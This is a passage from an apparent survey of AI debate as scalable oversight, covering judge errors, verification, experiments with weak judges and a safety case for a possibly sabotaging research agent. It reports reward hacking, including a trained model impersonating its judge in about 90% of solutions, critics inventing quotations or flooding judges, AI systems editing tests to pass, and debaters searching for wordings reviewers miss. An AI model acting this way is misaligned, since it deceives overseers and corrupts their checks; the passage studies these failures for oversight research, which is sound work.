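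Framing still affects the judgement when a language model replaces the person. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites evidence that model judges favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them.

The difference in the last row affects how far a verdict can be trusted. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a correct contract as one that human judgement accepts, so in their model the judge can't be mistaken. UK AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who can't tell from reading it whether or how it will run. The correct answer is then whatever happens when the code runs, and the judge's opinion is only evidence of it. A contract can be either kind of case. The lawyer's answer is final if the client wants a document that her lawyer approves, but it is a prediction of what a court will decide if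 she wants to win a future lawsuit.

### Random, shared and steered errors

When judges make mistakes, the obvious remedy is to ask more of them. If each judge is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of nine is wrong only when at least five of them are. The probability is

P = Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(9−k) ≈ 0.000033

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of nine. That is about 3 wrong verdicts in 100,000.

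The judges may instead share an error, for example because they all learned the same outdated rule. If the rule gives the wrong answer to 5% of questions, all nine judges get those questions wrong, and so does the majority. In a mixed case, the rule misleads everyone on 1% of questions, and independent slips bring each judge's error rate up to 5%:

| Judges | All errors independent | All errors shared | 1 point shared, 4 points independent |
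|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 5% | 1.0% |

Adding more judges can't bring the last column below 1%. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors of this kind in scalable oversight. Nine copies of one model could be worse than nine people. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that shared weights, data and training may make AI systems' outputs more correlated than people's.

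The debaters also influence which question reaches the judge. A lawyer who is wrong on 1 question in 1,000 would decide 99.9% of debates correctly if the final questions came up at random. But Alice, who wants to hide a harmful clause, can word it in many ways. If the lawyer would overlook the harm in one wording out of 1,000 and Alice can predict which, she uses that wording and the lawyer's error rate becomes 100%.

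If Alice can't predict the lawyer's mistakes, she can search for them. If each wording has an independent 0.1% chance of getting past the lawyer, Alice has a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 wordings works, and more than a 99% chance with 5,000. Training can do this search without Alice intending it, because it rewards whichever wordings win. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes the same effect in AI systems that do research, where optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

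Bob can exploit the judge's errors too. If the expert in the caffeine review would misjudge just one of the 800 studies, and a dishonest Bob knows which one, he can win by attacking Alice's correct answer about it. If Alice foresees the mistake, she can protect herself by giving the answer the expert will give instead of the true one, but then the mistake becomes part of the review.

The relevant measure is therefore the judge's error rate on the worst question the debaters can reach, and average accuracy is a poor guide to it. Asking nine lawyers helps only if different lawyers are misled by different wordings. The protocol of Li and colleagues picks the subclaim at random, so Alice can't choose which of her subclaims a person sees, but she still writes all of them.

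A dishonest server in refereed delegation can also steer the search, but this helps it only if the referee executes some instruction wrongly. A bug in one rarely used instruction could be enough.

### What the theory covers

Debate theory handles random errors best. The doubly-efficient protocol for experts who disagree treats each answer as a random draw, but it measures correctness against the experts' probabilities. So if 80% of experts share a misconception, Alice has to predict that 80% of them will repeat it.

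In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when some of the oracle's answers are wrong. They suggested two versions of the problem. In one, the oracle may err on any set of questions up to a limited size. In the other, the set is random, but the wrong answers in it may be anything. The first version is closer to the lawyer's case, since there is no reason to expect her blind spots to be random.

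Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, also models people as a random oracle, but he requires the procedure that consults them to be safe even when their answers are systematically wrong. Wei Dai, a reader, asked how to choose ε, the share of errors to allow for. The robust computations of Chen and colleagues raise the same question. They would tolerate a share ε of wrong human answers for the same reason they tolerate a share ε of lies by the prover. But if debaters can fill an argument with questions the judge tends to get wrong, the share of errors in that argument can be far higher than the share among all questions.

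### When a person carries out the check wrongly

Zhang and colleagues study a person who questions a single language model about a claim, and they include the person's mistakes in the calculation. In their main example, a model has written a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Beforehand, the organiser lists all the requirements, for example that sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. In each round, she picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule if any check fails.

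Two numbers describe a check:

- q is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly. If at least one of J requirements fails, q = 1 − 1/J.
- c is a lower limit on the chance that the person carries out the check correctly, whatever the model has told her.

A false claim is certain to fail only if the check finds a problem and the person carries it out correctly. Its chance of passing one round is therefore at most

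q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The organiser starts with an evidence value of 1, multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check, sets it to zero after a failed one, and accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ. If the claim is false, the model passes each check with probability at most q̄, so the value doesn't grow on average. It therefore reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. For δ = 0.05, the value has to reach 20, and the organiser accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time, whatever strategy the model uses.

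A true claim has to pass every round. If the model gives an adequate answer with probability at least a, the organiser accepts a true claim after K rounds with probability at least (a × c)^K. More rounds therefore protect better against false claims but also give a true claim more chances to fail.

With 100 requirements, c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the organiser needs 332 passed checks. Zhang and colleagues note that checking a schedule like this doesn't fit a budget of 20 rounds. The guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule also falls to 0.9^332, or about 6 × 10^−16. To raise it to 90%, the organiser could make at most one mistake in about 2,800 checks, even if the model always answered adequately. Checking every requirement twice would take only 200 checks and miss a conflict at most 1% of the time. As with the million contract clauses, a single prover can't help much when one hidden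 fault makes the claim false.

Small checks work better when each can expose any error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person checking the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. She can multiply the matrices herself or use a test by Rūsiņš Freivalds, which multiplies both sides of the equation by a random list of 0s and 1s and compares the results. The test needs much less arithmetic, and a wrong product passes it at most half the time.

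| Method, with the same total effort | Accepts a wrong product | Accepts a correct product |
|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | At most 6.2% | At least 93.8% |
| Five Freivalds tests | At most 3.3% | At least 91.1% |

Only the five tests meet the targets of at most 5% and at least 90%. But the figures depend on assumptions about how demanding each task is. If direct multiplication were half as demanding, it would meet both targets too.

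The limit c must hold after every possible conversation, including one where the model gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check. Zhang and colleagues stress that an average success rate isn't evidence for such a limit. On a question in the lawyer's blind spot, c is 0 and the formula gives q̄ = 1, so a passed check adds no evidence.

Nobody has yet tested whether people can carry out the proposed checks reliably. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a second language model took the person's place. In one simulation, this second model accepted 18 of 198 answers that the first model knew to be wrong and defended strategically. But it chose its own challenges and had no fixed threshold for accepting a claim, so the result provides little information about q or c.

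### Making the last step mechanical

Some debates can end in a computation instead of a human judgement. If Alice writes a mathematical proof in Lean, for example, she can't win by wording it cleverly, because a correctly built checker accepts only valid proofs.

If Alice claims that her program always works, Bob can name an input on which it fails, and the referee can run the program on that input. One failure refutes the claim. Passed tests are weaker evidence, and the system being tested must be kept from tampering with them. Li and colleagues report that AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often edit test cases so that they always pass.

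A computer can also check whether a quotation appears in its source. Suppose Alice quotes a study as finding that "caffeine improved exam results". The check succeeds even if the full sentence is "We found no evidence that caffeine improved exam results". Bob can expose the omission by quoting the whole sentence, so the debate makes the check more useful. But even an accurate quotation may come from a study that is wrong.

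Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to answer a question and then prove its answer to a referee. People program the referee by hand and prove mathematically that it accepts any given wrong answer with at most a small probability s, whatever the model does. The model only has to do well on average. It is β-self-proving if the referee accepts its answers with probability at least β on inputs drawn from a given distribution.

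At least a fraction β − s of the model's answers are then correct, which is 94% when β = 0.95 and s = 0.01. The referee also rejects nearly all the wrong answers, whereas a user with only a benchmark score of 94% would not know which answers were wrong.

Amit and colleagues tried this with a model that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Such answers can have very short proofs. For 84 and 60, the answer is 12, and a proof can use the equation

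12 = 3 × 60 − 2 × 84

The referee checks the equation and confirms that 12 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 60 also divides the right-hand side, so it divides 12 and can't be larger than 12.

There are two training methods. In the first, the model imitates conversations that ended with the referee accepting a correct answer. In the second, it generates its own conversations and learns from those in which it convinced the referee, which works only if it already succeeds some of the time.

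The referee's guarantee holds for every input, so a dishonest model can't defeat it by searching for an input where it fails. No human judge can offer such a guarantee, but the referee's method works only for questions with a precisely defined right answer and a known interactive proof. Amit and colleagues count models that write Lean proofs as a special case, but treat proofs in ordinary language as fundamentally different.

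### Critics who check the critics

DeepSeekMath-V2, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lies between these two cases. It writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which no simple program can check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second model as a verifier. Experts scored sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier had to list the flaws in each proof and predict the experts' score.

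At first, the reward depended only on the format and the score. The verifier could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right score and inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues added a meta-verifier, which judges whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score, and trained it on experts' ratings of critiques. The average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so the figure doesn't account for mistakes that both models overlook.

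As the proofs became harder to check, Shao and colleagues automated the labelling of new training examples:

1. The verifier writes several independent critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each critique that reports a flaw several times, and a majority of the assessments decides whether the critique is valid.
3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no critique reports a valid flaw, the proof gets a 1.
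4. Shao and colleagues discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements. The procedure relies on the idea that checking a criticism is easier than finding a flaw, which is also part of the case for debate. Li and colleagues describe the procedure as debate-like.

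The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, according to experts who marked its best proofs. On these problems, it revised its proofs until one passed all 64 of its own checks, or for a maximum of 16 rounds. If each check had an independent 10% chance of detecting a certain flaw, the flaw would go undetected only about 0.1% of the time. But if the model can't recognise that kind of flaw, running more checks doesn't help.

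A Lean proof doesn't carry this risk, but someone first has to translate the problem into Lean's formal language. DeepSeekMath-V2 works on the problem as written, which avoids translation errors, but it relies on a learned judgement instead of an exact check.

### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Zhang and colleagues point out that checking a formal proof doesn't show that the formal claim matches the original one. For example, suppose a company wants a program that sorts its customer list, and the formal requirement is only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The company also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input.

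A statement can also be true for a trivial reason. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a square number" has a valid proof, because there are no such primes. If a mistake in translation produces impossible conditions, Alice can prove anything about the cases that meet them.

A person can check the requirements for a sorting program in a minute, even if the proof that the program meets them runs to thousands of lines. This saves a lot of human effort, but only where someone can write the requirements down formally. Zhang and colleagues exclude preferences, creative work and contested judgements from their guarantees because these have no agreed test of truth.

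It also matters who writes the formal statement. If people write it before the debate and reuse it for many programs, they can take their time, and Alice can't influence the wording. If Alice writes it, she can search for a version that looks right to the person who approves it but leaves out the condition she wants to violate, just as she searched for a way to word the harmful clause.

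## What experiments with weak judges have found

The theorems assume debaters who play well and, in most cases, a judge who makes no mistakes. Experiments can show how close people and language models come to meeting these assumptions. In most experiments, a weaker judge reads a debate about a question with a known answer, and the experimenters count how often the judge answers correctly.

### Consultancy as the comparison

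A judge may do better after a debate simply because an expert explained something. Experimenters therefore compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Zhang and colleagues trace this comparison to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023). Experimenters usually have the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy resembles ordinary training on human ratings, where a person hears only from the system they are rating.

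Consultancy can be too weak a baseline for debate. In a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in one earlier study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If the consultant is right half the time and the judge believes it equally often either way, the judge's accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%, no better than chance. Debate could beat that and still leave the judge less accurate than it would be answering alone. Some newer studies therefore also test the judge alone, or use open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

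### Judges who can't see the text

The early experiments used reading comprehension questions about long stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help human judges. A year later, Michael and colleagues allowed longer debates, and their judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Many errors in consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent could have quoted.

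Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This supports the hope that skill helps the honest side more than the dishonest one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained its debaters by self-play, with a judge trained to give well-calibrated probabilities. According to Michael, debate was the only method in that study for which stronger debaters led to significantly more accurate judges.

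These judges lacked information, not computing power. Most of them could probably have answered the questions themselves if they had been allowed to read the story. The debaters had to find the right passage and show it to the judge, much as the debaters in the MNIST experiment revealed pixels. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the text too.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, code and logic problems that the judge could see in full. On these problems, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't consistently beat a judge that answered alone. These problems are more relevant to the theorems, because the referee in a formula game can read the whole formula and lacks only the time to work out whether it is true.

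### Judges who start with a wrong belief

In the 2018 theorem, the judge's verdict counts as the truth, even if the judge has false beliefs. Two recent experiments tested whether debate can correct such beliefs.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19 judged claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy also tended to make people more confident, whether or not they were right.

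*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics that few of them knew, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half began with a false belief about their topic, for example that such aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended opposite statements in three turns each, of at most 100 words per turn. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

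In the first result, judges started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, and the debates improved their accuracy but didn't clearly bring it above that level. The percentages fit 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debates and 53 after, so the final figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Taking a vote among several judges helped more. Group votes weighted by confidence were right 45.8% of the time before the debates and 65.3% afterwards. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve the results.

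Language models did worse as judges. When they weren't instructed to hold any beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to learn from the debates.

The same paper tested panels of models, some of which were told to hold a false belief. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. In panels of three copies of one model, outvoted judges gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In mixed panels of seven, this pattern reversed, with outvoted judges giving up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. This fits the concern that judges who share an error can't correct each other, although the mixed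 panels also differed in the personas their members had to adopt.

### Judges who see everything but are less able

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) came closer to the theoretical setting. The judges had access to the whole problem and the proposed answer, and were weaker only because they were less capable models. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The study compared debate with open consultancy, so the proposer defended its own answer in both cases.

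The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge who approves everything scores badly even if most answers are correct.

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate, in points | Correct verdicts in which the judge checked the answer: consultancy, debate |
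|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99%, 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |

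Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. For instance, the critic might give an input on which the program fails, and the judge could then work through that input. This is the more valuable kind of correction in training, because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for giving it.

The difference in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which pairs benefited, since the first two pairs in the table have almost the same gap but only one gained. Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge often treated the critic's objection as one more opinion to summarise. Because there were only five pairs and the two conditions failed together,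 the experiment can't show which matters more.

The theorems assume the second condition, since their referee always checks the step that Bob disputes. But adding a critic seems to have made gpt-oss-20B less likely to check for itself. It did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts when there was only a proposer, and in 31% when there was also a critic.

In the pairs that improved, verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed 94–99% of the time, so the critic's first message accounted for the whole gain. The experiment is therefore evidence that one critical reply helps, but not that the long debates the PSPACE theorem relies on would help.

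### How wide the gap can be

A method for supervising much stronger systems has to keep working as the gap between judge and debater grows. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled the effect of this gap using Elo ratings, which predict results in chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. They estimated how a system's general rating translates into skill at four oversight games. They modelled this skill as flat while the system is too weak to understand the game, then rising, then levelling off once the system has mastered it.

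They used these curves to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. One failure can break the chain, so if three steps each succeed 80% of the time independently, the whole chain succeeds only about 51% of the time.

| Game | Estimated success of nested oversight across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden enemies | 13.5% |
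| Finding back doors in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate did best by a wide margin, but it is still estimated to fail almost half the time, and success rates fall further when the supervised systems are stronger. These rates are calculated from fitted curves, so they depend on those curves holding for systems that nobody has tested.

Other results suggest that debate needs a judge weak enough to benefit from help but able to follow the argument. In 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, and also when the judge and debaters were the same model. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a cooperative format, in which two models try to resolve their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with cooperation than with debate, while two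 stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The comparison used only one pair of arguing models, but it suggests that a weak judge may struggle to choose between two sophisticated opponents.

The human results don't fit this pattern neatly. The gap between the people and Claude Opus 4.5 was presumably the largest in that study, yet people benefited and small models did not. People differ from small models in many other ways, so "weak judge" may be too crude a category.

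### Training models to win debates

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but most experiments only test systems that are already trained. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, is the most informative exception so far. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model acts as the judge and its verdicts become the training reward. Reward hacking means exploiting the judge's errors to earn that reward.

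The experimenters trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the trained model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether her answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution and received a higher reward the less the judge believed Alice. A third version rewarded Alice directly for correct answers. In the other two, the experimenters used the correct answers only to measure progress.

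| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after hearing Bob | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with Bob in the game, whereas in the baseline Alice's accuracy fell after the peak while her reward kept rising. In the baseline, she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and she did this in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and it checked less. Stable accuracy is a great advantage for tasks without known answers, where developers couldn't tell when to stop training.

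Although one version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, his reward gave him a reason to attack them, and late in training he rarely conceded. He pointed out real gaps but also quibbled about the wording of problems. When he could write as much as he liked, he won almost every debate by overwhelming the judge with text. The experimenters had to limit him to between 50 and 150 words, which also left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. They think that training by debate will usually lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. They also describe a concurrent experiment on easier problems in which Alice's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to defeat correct solutions with spurious objections.

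In another test, they instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overcame this instruction, and she ended up about as accurate as before. That is encouraging, but an instruction is much easier to unlearn than a goal a model acquired during training.

The experimenters also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, a rebuttal from Alice did help, raising accuracy nearly to that of the normal judge who heard only Bob's critique. This is some of the best evidence for the central idea of the theorems, that more argument can make up for a weaker judge. The arguments were less reassuring, because Bob invented quotations and Alice answered in capital letters.

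Another experiment tested the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The experimenters trained Bob separately, using the correct answers to reward him whenever he led the judge to the right verdict. He improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded him for classifying solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do so reasonably well. The model could therefore learn to recognise correct solutions, but had trouble persuading this judge of the right verdict.

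### Does a better opponent make Alice more honest?

In the theorems, a false claim fails because Bob finds the best reply, so a stronger Bob should make lying harder. The research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) tested this without training any models. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, or more than 52,000 responses per problem. A weaker model scored them. The researchers could then imitate training by choosing the solutions, critiques or rebuttals that scored best for the debater making them.

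The main tests used 28 problems in programming, formal proofs in Lean and grid puzzles. On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, because the judge preferred some wrong solutions. Adding a critique fixed this, but choosing the strongest critique instead of a random one made no measurable difference to accuracy.

Bob's skill may still matter despite this null result. The differences may have been too small to detect with so few problems, or ordinary critiques may already have been good enough. A wrong program often fails on some simple input, which Bob can find without playing perfectly. His skill should matter more when Alice's mistake is hard to find, and Arcadia Alignment plans to look for problems with such mistakes.

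Rebuttals raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean problems. On those problems, letting Alice reason at greater length before she answered worked better than using the same amount of text for debate.

### How the experiments differ from the theorems

Nearly all these debates were single conversations, which the judge weighed as a whole. The AI company Anthropic (2023) said its own experiments had no tree of claims and didn't ask the judge to focus on a single point of disagreement. The company expected this design to make debate less brittle, but thought some questions would take an extreme amount of resources to settle or become impossible to settle. Elasky and colleagues likewise distinguish their protocol from doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate.

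The judge in a free-form debate has to understand both sides' arguments and decide which is stronger overall, while the judge in the theorem only has to rule on one small claim. Experiments with free-form debate therefore can't confirm or refute the theorem. A judge who can't weigh two arguments may still be able to check one fact, and a judge who picks the right side may have relied on general knowledge or on which side sounded more confident.

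A few experiments restricted what the judge could see. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument, without the context that might have made it clear. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. The study tested the last step of a debate more directly than most later work did.

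The human debates at OpenAI used recursive rules, and Guan and Hou trained their small models with a prover-estimator protocol. But no experiment described here tests whether a capable model can split a hard problem into subclaims that satisfy a limit on ρ, or whether people can judge those subclaims.

Most of the experiments also measure average accuracy on claims the experimenters chose, so they don't show how well the same judges would do against a debater that looks for their blind spots.

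## Why either debater would be honest

Refereed delegation gives the right result if at least one server is honest, and the client has to assume that one is. The client can make this assumption more plausible by renting servers from rival companies. In AI debate, the two debaters are often copies of one model, so if one copy tends to mislead the judge, the other probably does too. The designers of debate therefore don't assume that either debater is honest. They reward the debater that wins and hope that honesty is the best way to win.

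For this to work, the rules must make honesty a winning strategy, and training must then find that strategy. The theorems deal only with the rules.

### A winning strategy that nobody finds

In the board game Hex, two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and one of them always succeeds. John Nash proved in the 1940s that the first player can force a win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then use that strategy, because an extra stone is never a disadvantage. So the second player can't have a winning strategy, which means the first player does. The proof doesn't identify any good moves, and on large boards nobody knows a winning strategy.

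The theorems about debate are more helpful, because most of them describe what an honest debater should do. But a model in training doesn't follow that description. Training makes small changes to what the model already does and strengthens those that win. It can get stuck where no small change helps either debater, even though a very different strategy would do better.

### Dominant strategies and Stackelberg equilibria

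In a small invented game, Alice can be honest or tell one of two lies, and Bob has time to check for only one of the lies. The table gives Alice's payoffs. Bob loses whatever she gains.

| Alice's strategy | Bob checks for lie 1 | Bob checks for lie 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1 | 1 |
| Lie 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Lie 2 | 2 | −1 |

A strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the other player does. Honesty isn't dominant for Alice here, because lie 1 gives her a higher payoff than honesty when Bob checks for lie 2. Bob has no dominant strategy either.

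In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) sees it and chooses the best reply. The leader picks the strategy that earns the most once the follower has replied. If Alice leads, each lie earns her −1 because Bob checks for it, while honesty earns her 1, so she does best to be honest.

Training may not lead Alice to honesty. Suppose each debater adapts to what the other did last. Bob checks for lie 1, so Alice switches to lie 2. Bob then checks for lie 2, so Alice returns to lie 1. They can continue like this forever without Alice ever trying honesty.

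If Alice scored 1 instead of 2 for an undetected lie, honesty would be her dominant strategy. This is the case in Li and colleagues' sampling protocol, where an honest Alice with a sufficiently robust argument always wins, so no lie can do better. Bob can also use the same strategy against every opponent, checking how sensitive the argument is and then sampling a subclaim. In the earlier example, 293 debates gave him at least a 99% chance of catching a lie. Knowing where Alice was lying could raise that chance by at most one percentage point. The doubly-efficient protocols also give the honest side one strategy that works against all opponents.

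Prover-estimator debate guarantees only a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice leads. An honest Alice does well against any Bob, so she can commit first. Bob needs probabilities that this particular Alice can't distinguish from the truth, and the proof constructs them by consulting copies of her many times. If training changes Alice, Bob may need new probabilities.

Li and colleagues say that training for dominant strategies is much more stable and tractable in practice. They don't test this, but it is plausible, since Bob's best strategy in their protocol doesn't change every time Alice changes hers.

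The equilibrium theorem for prover-estimator debate also demands a lot from training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Alice answers more than a share 1 − 5ε of questions correctly if three quantities are small enough:

- the share of questions on which she can't answer every subclaim
- the share on which her argument isn't stable
- the amount by which either player falls short of its best payoff

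Each must be no more than about ε/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 1%, this limit is 0.01/256, or about 0.00004. For a guarantee of 95% accuracy, Alice can therefore lack a stable argument on only about 1 question in 25,600. Training might work under looser conditions, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that developers can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded, because her payoff falls below a known threshold if she is wrong too often. This test works only if Bob plays close to his best reply. In the invented game, if Bob only checks for lie 1, an Alice who tells lie 2 earns twice as much as an honest Alice.

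### Learning a game with too many moves to list

The invented game has three strategies for Alice, but a debater can choose among all possible texts. If a statement is n bits long, there are N = 2^n possible moves, and n may be in the hundreds or thousands. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how players can learn a game this large through repeated play.

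Regret measures how well a player learns. It is the difference between what the player earned and what it would have earned by repeating the best single move throughout. Suppose Alice changes her lie every round and Bob always changes his check in time to catch her. After 100 rounds she has earned −100, while honesty would have earned her 100, so her regret is 200. If both players bring their average regret per round close to zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium. In the invented game, Alice is almost always honest at that equilibrium.

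Standard methods update a weight for every move, which is impossible when 1,000-bit statements allow 2^1000 moves. Chen and colleagues instead assume that each player has an optimisation oracle, which finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. A capable AI model could approximate one. According to an earlier result by Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren, exact best replies aren't enough, because an efficient player's regret can still be on the order of √N, where N is the number of moves. Here √N is about 3 × 10^150.

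Adding random noise to the rewards before looking for the best reply solves this problem, because it stops a player from jumping predictably between replies, as Alice does between her lies. Regret over T rounds then grows only like √(T ln N). For 1,000-bit statements, ln N is about 693, so the average regret falls to about 0.01 after 7 million rounds, ignoring constant factors. Chen and colleagues extend this to a stricter kind of regret, which also counts what a player would have gained by replacing every use of one move with another.

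These results assume an oracle that can do the hardest part of the task, finding the best of 2^1000 texts, in a single step. Ordinary training only searches for improvements close to what the model already does. In addition, the guarantee applies to average play over all rounds, but a company would normally deploy the final model.

### The premises of a safety case

Developers write a safety case to show, with evidence, why a system won't cause serious harm where they plan to use it. Buhl and three co-authors sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking data. The agent works in a data centre without an outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour. It then sends back a paper, and the developers reset the data centre. They train the agent through debate before and during this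 work.

The argument needs all of the following premises:

| Stage | Premise | Possible support | Does a complexity theorem supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Debaters with realistic computing power can play the equilibrium | A proof | Partly, under the protocol's conditions |
| Game | Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every argument and counterargument | A proof | For stable arguments |
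| Game | Examining everything would lead to the truth | Trials with human judges, and theory about which truths people can argue for | No |
| Training | Training has settled down | Rewards that no longer rise | No |
| Training | It has settled on the best strategies, including those far from the current ones | Evidence that the models have explored enough | No |
| Deployment | Errors stay rare | Continued training | No |
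| Deployment | Rare errors can't cause serious harm | An analysis of what sabotage would require | No |

The third premise can fail even if the debaters play perfectly. An experienced researcher who has seen hundreds of experiments may sense which one will work but be unable to break that judgment down into subclaims. Conversely, a debater might argue for something false by using a term differently in separate subclaims. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Buhl had in mind, lacks the cross-examination that could expose this. Judges, and any model that predicts their verdicts, must also be free of large systematic errors.

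In the sketch, Buhl treats each of the agent's remaining errors as if the agent had chosen it to do as much damage as possible, then argues that sabotage would require more bad actions than the agent is likely to take in one run. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, 0.1% of actions are bad, and sabotage requires 10 bad actions. If errors are independent, only about one run in ten million will contain 10 or more bad actions.

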